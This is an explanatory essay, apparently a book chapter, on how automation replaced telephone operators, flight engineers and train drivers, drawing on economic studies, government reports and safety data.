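At a manual exchange, a lamp lit on the switchboard when a caller was waiting. An "A" operator plugged a cord into the caller's line and asked for the number. Sometimes she could complete the call herself, but she usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other line (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). A call to another exchange could also need a third operator at a "tandem" board. At busy times, an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator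 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets.

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. The local operator was allegedly married to a competitor and diverting Strowger's calls. The developed version of his switch had a metal arm that could reach any of 100 contacts, arranged in ten rows of ten. One electromagnet raised the arm a row at a time and another turned it along the row. The caller's dial sent one electrical pulse for a 1, two for a 2, and so on up to ten for a 0.

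In an exchange with 10,000 lines, a call to 4273 would go like this:

1. The caller lifts the receiver, and the exchange connects the line to a free switch called the first selector.
2. The caller dials 4. The first selector's arm rises to the fourth row, then turns until it finds a free path to a second selector for numbers beginning with 4.
3. The caller dials 2. The second selector's arm rises to the second row and finds a free path to a connector, the last switch in the chain, which serves lines 4200 to 4299.
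4. The caller dials 7, and the connector's arm rises to the seventh row.
5. The caller dials 3, and the arm turns to the third contact, which is line 4273. The connector rings the telephone or, if the line is busy, returns a busy signal.

Engineers called this a step-by-step system because each digit moved the call one step further. It did the work of both the A and B operators on a local call, except for timing and billing.

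### Why AT&T waited

The first commercial Strowger exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T, whose Bell System companies ran most of the country's telephones, began testing automatic equipment in 1902, but its early trials showed no material savings and no improvement in service over operators, who were already fast and accurate. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, expecting it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

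Telephone companies automated large cities first because manual service became more complicated as the network grew. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so an exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in big cities had to learn more exchange names and reach more switchboard positions, and more of their calls had to pass through a second or third operator.

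Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual switching as growing with the number of possible connections, so that doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the cost. That probably overstates the growth, because operators' work depended on the number of calls made, and people with twice as many possible contacts don't make twice as many calls. Industry figures reproduced in their paper show employees per million calls falling from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before Bell began converting. These national averages could hide rising costs in the largest cities, but they don't suggest that labour per call was rising sharply everywhere.

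They argue mainly that AT&T had built nearly everything else around its operators. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but dials had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also needed new telephones, new directories, and another way to record calls for billing. Its accountants had to replace operators' wages, which varied with the number of calls, with the largely fixed cost of machinery, and regulators had to approve any price changes.

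Manual and dial exchanges had to work together for decades. AT&T developed semi-mechanical switchboards so that customers with and without dials could call each other. Telephone companies taught customers to dial through newspapers, films and demonstrations, and some customers resented having to dial. Preparing a single exchange took two or three years, but the cutover, when workers disconnected the switchboards and connected the new equipment, took only minutes.

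Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how these connections could make a useful machine unprofitable. The model has several departments, each of which does its own work and depends on switching. A department's cost per unit starts at 1. It falls by *α*/2 if the firm automates switching, by another *α*/2 if the firm automates the department's own work, and by *β* if the two are both manual or both automatic.

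| What the firm automates | Cost per unit | With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *β* | 0.85 |
| Switching only | 1 − *α*/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − *α* − *β* | 0.65 |

With these illustrative values, automating only the switchboard raises costs, even if the machine is free. Automating everything lowers them, but only a large market justifies buying new equipment for every department.

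The model assumes that mismatched technology is costly but doesn't measure how costly it was at AT&T. Census records provide the evidence that other work changed too. After a city's first cutover, telephone companies there employed about 36% fewer women as operators, on the paper's main estimate. (The paper's text gives the drop as "nearly 50%", but the estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 36%.) The companies also employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

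These changes show that a cutover reorganised a telephone company, but they don't establish that the need to reorganise caused the delay. AT&T's own history attributed the delay to technology that was not advanced enough to justify using it. That may be a sufficient explanation until about 1917. The organisational argument better explains why AT&T needed much more than a good switch before it could convert whole cities.

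### Independents, wages and competition

Independent telephone companies adopted automatic switching first. Thousands of them entered the business after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and a handful bought Strowger equipment, especially for small rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. Some installations were in cities. In 1904 AT&T's engineers studied Strowger exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and elsewhere, which gave AT&T a chance to learn from the independents' experience.

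Competition doesn't seem to have pushed AT&T to automate. Its share of US telephones was lowest in 1907, at 51%, when competition should have been strongest. The share had recovered to 63% by 1917 and reached 79% in 1932, so AT&T carried out its first big wave of automation while its rivals' share was shrinking.

AT&T's managers complained about rising wages and a lack of suitable operators, and according to a 1930 memo, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But a general shortage of workers does not fully explain the switch to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to get dial service. The share of young women working as operators, however, had been growing quickly before cutovers. This suggests that AT&T's own growth was using up the supply, though employment rates are only a rough measure of how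 hard it was to hire. Cities with operators' unions by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a cutover by 1940, but earlier strikes made no clear difference.

Regulation gave AT&T another reason to invest. Regulators limited its return on capital, so spending more on equipment helped it argue for higher rates. Newspapers reported rate increases alongside some cutovers. AT&T could recover from its customers part of *K*, the cost of equipment in the condition for removing an operator.

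Feigenbaum and Gross think competition might have slowed AT&T's automation, because rivals would have divided the calls among themselves and each would have had fewer over which to spread the cost of a new exchange. They cite research on cement plants, which were less likely to buy efficient kilns when they faced more competition. They also note that the conversion from manual to automatic exchanges lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. State-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so these dates don't show how quickly competing companies would have converted.

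### From Norfolk to Santa Catalina

About 32% of Bell telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed new installations, and wartime limits on copper halted them almost completely. The last Bell exchange with local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, did not convert until 4 June 1978, and neither the Depression nor the copper limits lasted long enough to explain so late a date.

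City size explains more of the delay. Of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, which leaves out New York, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The figure was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Small exchanges had fewer calls over which to spread the cost of the equipment, and their switching was simpler, so automating it helped less. More than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

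The 1978 date applies only to the Bell System. The economist Alvin Roth recalls in *Telephones and telephone operators, as telephone exchanges became automated* (2024) that GTE, an independent company, still relied partly on human operators in Farmer City, Illinois, in 1980. He doesn't say whether they connected local calls.

For the first decade of conversion, the total number of operators kept rising:

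| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers | Bell telephones with dial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | Almost none |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | Almost none |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 60% |

The operators at other employers worked private switchboards in places such as hotels, hospitals and large offices. The number of operators in the two groups combined fell by only about 5% in the 1930s. As with Bessen's weavers, growing demand offset much of the labour that machines saved, but this did little to help operators in towns that had just converted.

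### What happened to the operators

Cities converted to automatic exchanges at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross measure the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). AT&T had no complete list of conversions, so they combined a company list of large cities with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages and identified 688 cities that had converted at least partly by April 1940. Most of their analysis uses cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all at once.

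The researchers compared the change in a city after its cutover with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted. Similar cities sometimes converted years apart. In Massachusetts, Lawrence got dial service in December 1924, Worcester in June 1930, and Lowell, ten miles from Lawrence, in March 1939. The comparison is fair if the cities would otherwise have followed similar paths. Employment, marriage and school enrolment among young women had been changing in similar ways before the cutovers, after adjusting for city size, which supports this assumption.

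The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately after a cutover, by 50 to 80%. The companion paper's estimate for all women aged 16 to 25 converts to about 41%, so the size of the drop depends on the group and the method. A cutover eliminated close to 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so many more women lost the chance to become operators than lost a job they already had.

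Young women who reached working age after a cutover were nevertheless about as likely to have a job as those in other cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, often for lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Depression. The finding of no overall decline is somewhat uncertain, because in the working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) could only just rule out, at roughly the 10% significance level, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

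Women who were already operators fared worse. They were hard to trace because many changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to link 27,473 operators from one census to the next. This was less than a fifth of the operators they started with, and they weighted the results to make the sample more representative. They compared each operator, where possible, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

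Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone-company operators than those whose city had not. Few had moved to another job at a telephone company or to a private switchboard. For women over 25 at the start, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Former operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

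A 1933 survey by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross also describe, followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before, even though the telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

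### The calls that still needed an operator

Automatic switching initially replaced operators only on local calls. Operators still set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers for callers who didn't have them, handled emergencies, and helped when a call failed. Companies gave this harder work to more experienced women. The share of telephone-company operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 72% in 1910 to 28% by 1940.

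Long-distance operators lost much of their work after 1951, when customers in Englewood, New Jersey, began dialling calls across the country themselves. To allow this, telephone companies again had to change numbering and billing, adding area codes and equipment that recorded each call automatically. Computers later took over more of the work on collect and credit-card calls. In directory assistance, computers first helped operators find numbers and later read the numbers to callers, and eventually people could look numbers up online. Direct-dial extensions and automated phone menus replaced operators at private switchboards.

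## Airliners: certification, unions and the shrinking flight deck crew

An airline cannot decide on its own how few people will fly its aircraft. Before a new type enters service, a government regulator certifies the smallest crew that may fly it. An airline can use a larger crew, and its contract with the pilots' union may require it to. To eliminate a cockpit position, airlines have therefore needed an aircraft designed for the smaller crew, a regulator willing to certify it, and pilots willing to fly it.

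### From one pilot to five posts, and down to two

Airliner crews grew before they shrank. Most American airliners in 1931 had a single pilot, according to McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). Copilots came into general use two years later, with the Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-2. Pan American began carrying mechanics who could make repairs in flight or at remote airfields, and in 1935 it made the flight engineer a formal member of its flying boat crews. By the 1940s, a long ocean flight could have five posts on the flight deck: captain, copilot, radio operator, navigator and flight engineer.

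Airlines later dropped three of the five. The dates below are approximate, because long-haul airlines generally kept each post longer than others did.

| Post | Work in flight | What took it over | When most airlines dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanging messages in Morse code | Voice radio that the pilots could use themselves | 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position over oceans, partly from the stars | Doppler radar and inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
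| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Simpler engines, automatic systems and central displays | 1960s to 2000s |

Inertial navigation needs no signal from outside the aircraft. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes track direction. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up the changes in speed to get the current speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled. Small errors build up over a long flight, but pilots can read their position from a display without taking star sightings.

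The radio operator and the navigator mainly gave the pilots information, so each post became unnecessary once the pilots could get that information directly. The flight engineer also operated machinery.

### Which machines removed a person

The autopilot did not eliminate any crew positions. Airlines adopted it in the 1930s, the same decade they added copilots and engineers. A basic autopilot uses gyroscopes to detect when the aircraft has drifted from its set heading or tilted away from level, and motors to move the control surfaces to correct it. Pilots had less steering to do, but they still had to navigate, talk to controllers and take over when the autopilot failed.

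The jet engine did much more to remove the flight engineer, because it eliminated equipment that needed adjusting. In 1958 a presidential board examined the jets that Eastern Air Lines had ordered. *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) listed equipment that would disappear along with piston engines, including propellers, the ignition system and cowl flaps, which regulate the air that cools the engine. Other systems would become more automatic. If one of the four generators failed, for example, a warning would come on and the other three would carry the load. The board found almost nothing that an engineer could repair in flight.

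Douglas designed the DC-9, a small jet that entered service in the mid-1960s, for two pilots. It simplified the systems, put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot, and placed the indicators where both could see them. The cockpit had ordinary dials and no flight management computer, which shows that airlines could do without a flight engineer on short-haul jets well before digital cockpits existed.

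Larger aircraft had more systems to watch, but in the 1980s centralised displays made it practical to fly them without an engineer too. Most of the engineer's job had been to scan a panel of gauges for early signs of trouble. On the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310, computers monitor the engines and other systems instead, and show faults on screens in front of the pilots.

The flight management computer arrived in the same generation of aircraft but mainly changed the pilots' own work. It stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, calculates economical speeds and altitudes, and steers through the autopilot. The pilots enter the plan and check what the computer does with it, which makes them supervisors in Sheridan's sense.

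Fly-by-wire also left the size of the flight deck crew unchanged. In these aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The Airbus A320, which brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988, had two pilots, as did the older jets it competed with. Concorde had an earlier analogue version and carried a flight engineer until it retired in 2003.

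### The 80,000-pound rule

In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then set American air safety rules, required a flight engineer on airliners with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). It acted after a series of accidents involving new four-engine aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, had argued that its members needed help. Most airlines and manufacturers opposed the rule. The exceptions among the airlines were Eastern and TWA, which had already committed to the Lockheed Constellation, an aircraft with an engineer's seat. They may have believed the rule would improve safety, but it also spared them from competing against airlines with smaller crews.

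Each engineer's seat created several jobs, about five at Eastern. The airline employed 554 flight engineers at the end of 1957. Early the next year it had 109 aircraft covered by the rule, according to the board's companion report on the engineers' dispute, Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958), *Report to the President by the Emergency Board*.

The rule did not settle whether the flight engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot, and some airlines hired mechanics while others used pilots. The flight engineers' union wanted Eastern to require mechanics' licences, and to keep the post even if the government dropped its rule. ALPA wanted a qualified pilot in every seat on the new turbine aircraft. Both unions threatened to strike, so President Eisenhower appointed two emergency boards with the same three members.

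Cole and colleagues mostly sided with the pilots on jets. They reasoned that jets would give the crew less mechanical work but more flying work, because everything would happen faster and the skies were getting crowded. A crew member with pilot training could relieve one of the pilots, help with navigation or land the aircraft in an emergency. But they found that airlines flying piston aircraft had good safety records with either kind of engineer.

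They also pointed out that the Air Force flew the KC-135, a military relative of the Boeing 707, without a flight engineer. They used this to argue that a mechanic was unnecessary, but it was equally good evidence that the post itself was unnecessary. The board could not change the federal rule, and all parties agreed that the pilots would need help on jets, so it recommended changing the qualifications for the post instead.

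To protect the existing engineers, the board proposed that they keep their jobs and seniority on piston and turboprop aircraft. Eastern would pay to train those who wanted to work on jets. Those engineers would need at least a commercial pilot's licence and an instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud.

In 1961 the National Mediation Board settled a dispute over the engineer's seat at another airline in the pilots' favour, which set off labour action elsewhere and led to a presidential commission. The outcome mattered later because a pilot who lost the engineer's seat, unlike a mechanic, could hope to move into another one.

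### A test of workload

In April 1965, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) abolished the weight rule for aircraft certified after the start of 1964. Manufacturers now had to show that their crew was large enough, given each member's workload, how easily they could reach the controls, and the kinds of flight the aircraft would make. The flight engineer's post had depended on the 80,000-pound limit, much as the locomotive fireman's had on a national agreement.

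Time-line analysis is one way to measure workload. The manufacturer lists every action a crew must perform during a flight, estimates how long each takes, and compares the total with the time available. It then compares the result with that of an earlier aircraft that crews already fly safely.

ALPA objected that averages could hide short periods of overload. If the pilots have 30 seconds of work in each of nine minutes and 66 seconds in the tenth, their average workload is only 56%, but they can't finish the tenth minute's work in time. The method also counts only visible actions, not mental effort, as Douglas conceded.

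Flight tests supplied the rest of the evidence. For the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with a digital guidance system, FAA and Douglas pilots flew typical routes as a "mini-airline". Each crew worked three days in a row, in heavy traffic and whatever weather they met, while testers simulated equipment failures and a pilot becoming incapacitated. The evaluators all agreed that two people could fly the aircraft safely. ALPA replied that the crews had made numerous errors even though their workload was supposedly low.

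The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but union contracts kept a third crew member in the cockpit at several airlines. In 1970 arbitrators required a crew of three on United's 737s for the length of the next contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. Another arbitrator let Aloha fly with two because Hawaii had good weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it in 1977, and a presidential board settled the dispute in favour of two in 1979. United and Western still carried three when the Task Force reported in July 1981.

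For more than a decade, some airlines flew the 737 with two pilots and others with three. The third pilot had no engineer's panel to run, so the job was mostly to help the other two and look out for traffic.

### The 1981 Task Force

ALPA challenged the FAA's approval of the DC-9-80, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed three people to review the decision: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. He also asked them whether two people could safely fly the coming Boeing 757 and 767.

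Two-person crews were already common. In 1980 they flew about 24% of the US scheduled airline fleet but 42% of its passenger departures, because their aircraft made many short flights.

Supporters of three-person crews mostly accepted that two-person aircraft were safe, but argued that a third person added a margin of safety. The third person could watch for other aircraft, handle calls from the cabin, catch errors, and help if a pilot collapsed. Supporters also said that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and could add work when it failed.

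Manufacturers, most airlines and many pilots replied that an underused crew member would get bored and distract the others. They thought the view from a seat further back was too poor to help much in spotting traffic. If a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave his seat to run the engineer's panel, whereas if one pilot collapsed in a two-person cockpit, the other could reach everything.

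McLucas and colleagues compiled a list of 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
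| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

They found a statistically significant difference only in the first row. Most of that difference came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s, and turbulence has little to do with crew size.

Whether two-person or three-person crews look safer on crew-related accidents depends on whether the rate is calculated per departure or per flight hour. The figures imply that flights averaged about 0.9 hours with two-person crews and 1.8 hours with three. Longer flights have a lower rate per hour because they add hours of cruising, when accidents are rare. McLucas and colleagues preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

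Even that comparison is imprecise, because it rests on few accidents. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. By a rough calculation, the true rate for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

Other records were mixed. Two-person crews filed significantly more voluntary reports of straying from their assigned altitude. Three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure, but almost the same number per hour. When three-person crews noticed a near-collision in time to act, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three were equally good lookouts, so the third person was contributing something. However, it doesn't show how often the pilots would have missed the aircraft without that person.

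Earlier studies had reached firmer conclusions than the data allowed. Boeing claimed that two-person crews were safer. The FAA also found a lower accident rate for them, but when the Task Force applied the FAA's rules consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents and the advantage disappeared. A study by United and ALPA found that the third person on a 737 spotted more traffic, but everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the result.

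The three members concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to be true of the 757, 767 and A310, provided these aircraft passed certification.

ALPA had asked for each new aircraft to be tested with both crew sizes. McLucas and colleagues rejected this because differences in training, procedures and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size. The objection was reasonable, but it left the union with no practical way to prove its case. The outcome depended heavily on the burden of proof, because the FAA's rules required a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew was sufficient, not that a larger one would be no better.

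### Redesigning the 767

Boeing had planned two-person and three-person versions of the 767, and the first aircraft were to have a flight engineer's station. After the Task Force reported, airlines switched to the two-person version, and Boeing converted aircraft it had already started building. Ansett, an Australian airline whose unions insisted on a flight engineer, was the only airline to operate the 767 with a three-person crew.

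The redesign removed the engineer's side panel and moved its controls within the pilots' reach. Computers took over routine adjustments and monitoring. ALPA complained that the redesign gave the pilots much of the engineer's work and that some information would no longer be continuously visible. Boeing answered that the automatic systems would monitor the aircraft more accurately than a person could.

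Airlines wanted to eliminate the flight engineer to save on wages. If a 767 needed five engineers, as Eastern's aircraft had, and each cost a hypothetical $60,000 a year, removing the position would save an airline $300,000 a year per aircraft, or $6 million over twenty years. The extra equipment cost comparatively little when Boeing built it into a new design, so *K* in the cost condition was small.

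Most airlines kept flight engineers on their Boeing 727s and older 747s until they retired the aircraft, rather than convert the cockpits. FedEx was an exception and paid to rebuild DC-10 freighters with two-person cockpits.

Competition gave airlines a stronger motive to shrink their crews. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines could enter with cheaper crews. McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to guard against established airlines lowering safety standards to cut costs. But the first jets with two-person crews were flying more than a decade before deregulation, and Frontier dropped its third pilot two years before it, so competition probably hastened the change rather than starting it.

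### Why the count has stayed at two

Removing the flight engineer left two people who could each fly the aircraft. Removing one of those pilots would be a much bigger change because it would leave no human backup.

Suppose a pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated during a flight, and airlines make 30 million flights a year. With one pilot on each flight, about 30 flights a year would have nobody able to fly the plane. With two pilots whose risks were independent, this would happen about once in 33,000 years. The risks are not fully independent, since both pilots could eat the same contaminated food, so airlines have them eat different meals. Still, removing the second pilot would increase the practical risk enormously, whereas removing a third would barely change it.

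The Task Force's records fit this reasoning. It found 59 incapacitations on US airline flights between 1971 and 1980, ten of them on aircraft with two-person crews. No known incapacitation had led to a fatal accident on a scheduled US airline, because another crew member had been able to take over.

An aircraft that could always land itself would weaken the argument for a second pilot. Some small private aircraft already have an emergency system that chooses an airport and lands if the pilot collapses. An airliner would also need to detect reliably when its pilot was no longer fit to fly.

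The second pilot is useful on ordinary flights too. One pilot can catch the other's mistake in setting an altitude or reading a checklist, and may notice if the other is tired. During an emergency, one usually flies while the other deals with the fault and talks to controllers.

### The European study of flying with one pilot

Manufacturers have approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry one or two extra so that the crew can take turns resting. Single-pilot operations would put only one pilot on the aircraft. European rules require two pilots on any airliner that has jet engines or more than nine passenger seats.

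Dutch and German aerospace researchers assessed the cruise proposal for EASA, which is not bound by their conclusions. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how two pilots handle each part of a flight today, including coordination, control of the aircraft, navigation and emergencies, and then examines what would change with one of them asleep. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep. In the other, crews handled normal flight and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

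They concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main problems were these:

- **Incapacitation.** In an earlier simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a colleague, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical commands would work poorly during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.
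- **Cross-checking.** Computers could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no full substitute for a colleague. A pilot checking their own work can repeat the original mistake.
- **Waking up.** A person's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. Pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period when something had gone wrong.
- **Workload.** After a system failure, one pilot would have to do work that two now share, and the available automation did not make up for this.
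- **Toilet breaks.** The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for 120 to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between visits on average, so the length of these periods is awkward even without a medical problem.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods while the other pilot naps in the seat or uses the toilet. A nap may last up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would make the periods of flying alone two or three times as long and a planned part of the flight.

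The finding does not show that the proposal would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work, because manufacturers did not give them details. The A320 experiment had few participants and detected no effect of sleepiness on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, so the 35-minute figure comes from earlier research.

The manufacturers also face a harder test than in 1981. By then, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures in the United States, and the Task Force could compare them with three-person jets. No airline has a comparable record of flying large jets with one pilot at the controls for hours at a time, and airlines can't easily build one without permission to start such flights.

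Pilots' unions, including ALPA and the European Cockpit Association, oppose both proposals and want at least two pilots on the flight deck throughout the flight. As in 1981, they have an interest in keeping the jobs, but their arguments about cross-checking and incapacitation largely match the researchers' concerns.

The savings are uncertain too. Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights partly because the law limits how long each pilot may be on duty. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not relax those limits for the new arrangement, so they expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training without gaining much.

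## Driverless trains: separating the track from everything else

Unlike an aircraft, a train can usually stop and wait when something fails. Trains designed to run without staff on board now carry passengers in about sixty cities, but most metro trains, and almost all main-line trains, still have a driver. The obstacle is usually not the driving but the driver's other work, which includes watching for people on the track, checking that nobody is caught in the doors and dealing with breakdowns. To run without drivers, a railway has to keep everything else off the track or find another way to do that work.

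### The grades of automation

Railways rank automatic trains by grade of automation (GoA). Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources* gives an example of each grade.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling disruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver | Street trams |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
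| GoA2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Paris line 3 |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Dubai Metro |

The last "automatic" overstates the automation. On a GoA4 line, control-room staff handle many disruptions, and mechanics or station staff go out to trains that can't be fixed remotely.

### What has to replace the driver

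The first step is automatic train protection, which applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or exceeds the speed limit, but the driver still drives. Automatic train operation then takes over the driving, including stopping at the right place along the platform.

Most fully automatic metros also use communications-based train control, in which each train continuously reports its position by radio. Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and keeps a train out of any block that another train occupies. If a block is 400 metres long and the train ahead has almost left it, the follower has to stay up to 400 metres further back than necessary, or 36 seconds of travel at 40 km/h. With radio reports, the protected zone can move with the train, so trains can run closer together. This is called moving block. Driverless operation doesn't strictly require communications-based train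 control. According to the International Association of Public Transport's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, 28% of fully automatic metro length did not use it.

At stations, something has to stop people from falling or climbing onto the track. In 2018, 77% of stations on fully automatic lines had platform doors, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. The main alternative is sensors that detect an intruder and stop the trains. Using data from 33 metro systems, Barron, Canavan and colleagues found in *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros* that platform doors added 4 to 15 seconds to each stop. On a round trip with 40 stops, that adds about three to ten minutes, so a line with a train every two minutes would need up to five more trains to keep the same frequency.

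The hardest part of a driver's job to replace is dealing with things that go wrong. Shinde and Marinov's examples include resetting an emergency handle that a passenger has pulled, fixing a jammed door, reporting people on the track, and leading an evacuation. Without a driver, control-room staff need cameras to see into the train, an intercom to talk to passengers, and a way to restart the train remotely or send someone to it. Before passengers walk out through a tunnel, staff must stop other trains, cut the power if the track has a live rail, and tell people which way to go. These measures don't prevent faults in the control system itself, which contributed to accidents in Washington in 2009 and Yokohama in 2019.

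### Automatic driving on the Victoria line

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with automatic driving. The driver closed the doors and pressed a pair of buttons, and the train ran to the next station and stopped by itself. Every train on the line still has a driver.

Paris had a similar experience on a larger scale. RATP Group's *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros* reports that by 1979, 90% of the city's metro network had automatic driving with staff on board. The city's first metro line with no staff on its trains, line 14, did not open until 1998.

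Automating most of a driver's work saves very little labour if some of it still has to be done on the train, because a driver with less to do can't be on two trains at once, whereas a weaver whose looms need less attention can look after more of them. Automatic driving can still pay for itself through steadier running and more frequent trains, so a railway may have good reason to stop at GoA2.

### New lines and conversions

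The early driverless lines were all newly built. Kobe opened one in 1981, Lille in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. Their designers could plan the stations, trains and signalling together, and the lines had no existing drivers.

Converting an old line means changing all of these while passengers keep using it. Nuremberg did this in 2009, after a period when driverless trains shared track with trains that had drivers. It used track sensors instead of platform doors.

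Line 1 of the Paris metro, opened in 1900, is the network's oldest and busiest. RATP, the public company that runs the metro, began a feasibility study in 2003 and finished converting the line to driverless trains in 2012. The project required replacing all the signalling equipment, according to a presentation published by the Florence School of Regulation (2016). RATP moved line 1's drivers to other lines or into supervisory jobs. Reassigning drivers becomes harder with each further conversion, because fewer lines still need them.

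Line 4, the second busiest, followed in 2023. METRO Magazine's *Siemens Mobility Celebrates Paris Metro Line 4 Automation* describes how RATP first tested the driverless trains without passengers, then gradually added them to the normal service. Metro Rail Today reports that line 13 is also due to be automated in stages, with new driver-operated trains from 2027, more platform screens in 2028 and full automation by 2032.

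Converting a metro to driverless operation may require replacing or rebuilding its trains as well as its signalling and platforms, which costs much less if the old equipment was about to wear out anyway. UITP estimates that a well-timed conversion can recover its cost within a decade, the International Railway Journal reported. UITP nevertheless expected conversions to make up less than 7% of the growth in automatic metros between 2018 and 2028, with all the conversions in Europe.

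### Staffing and reliability

The best comparison of staffing comes from researchers at Imperial College London, who run benchmarking groups for the world's metros. In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* (2015), Cohen, Barron and colleagues collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews, and concluded that running trains unattended could reduce staff numbers by 30 to 70%.

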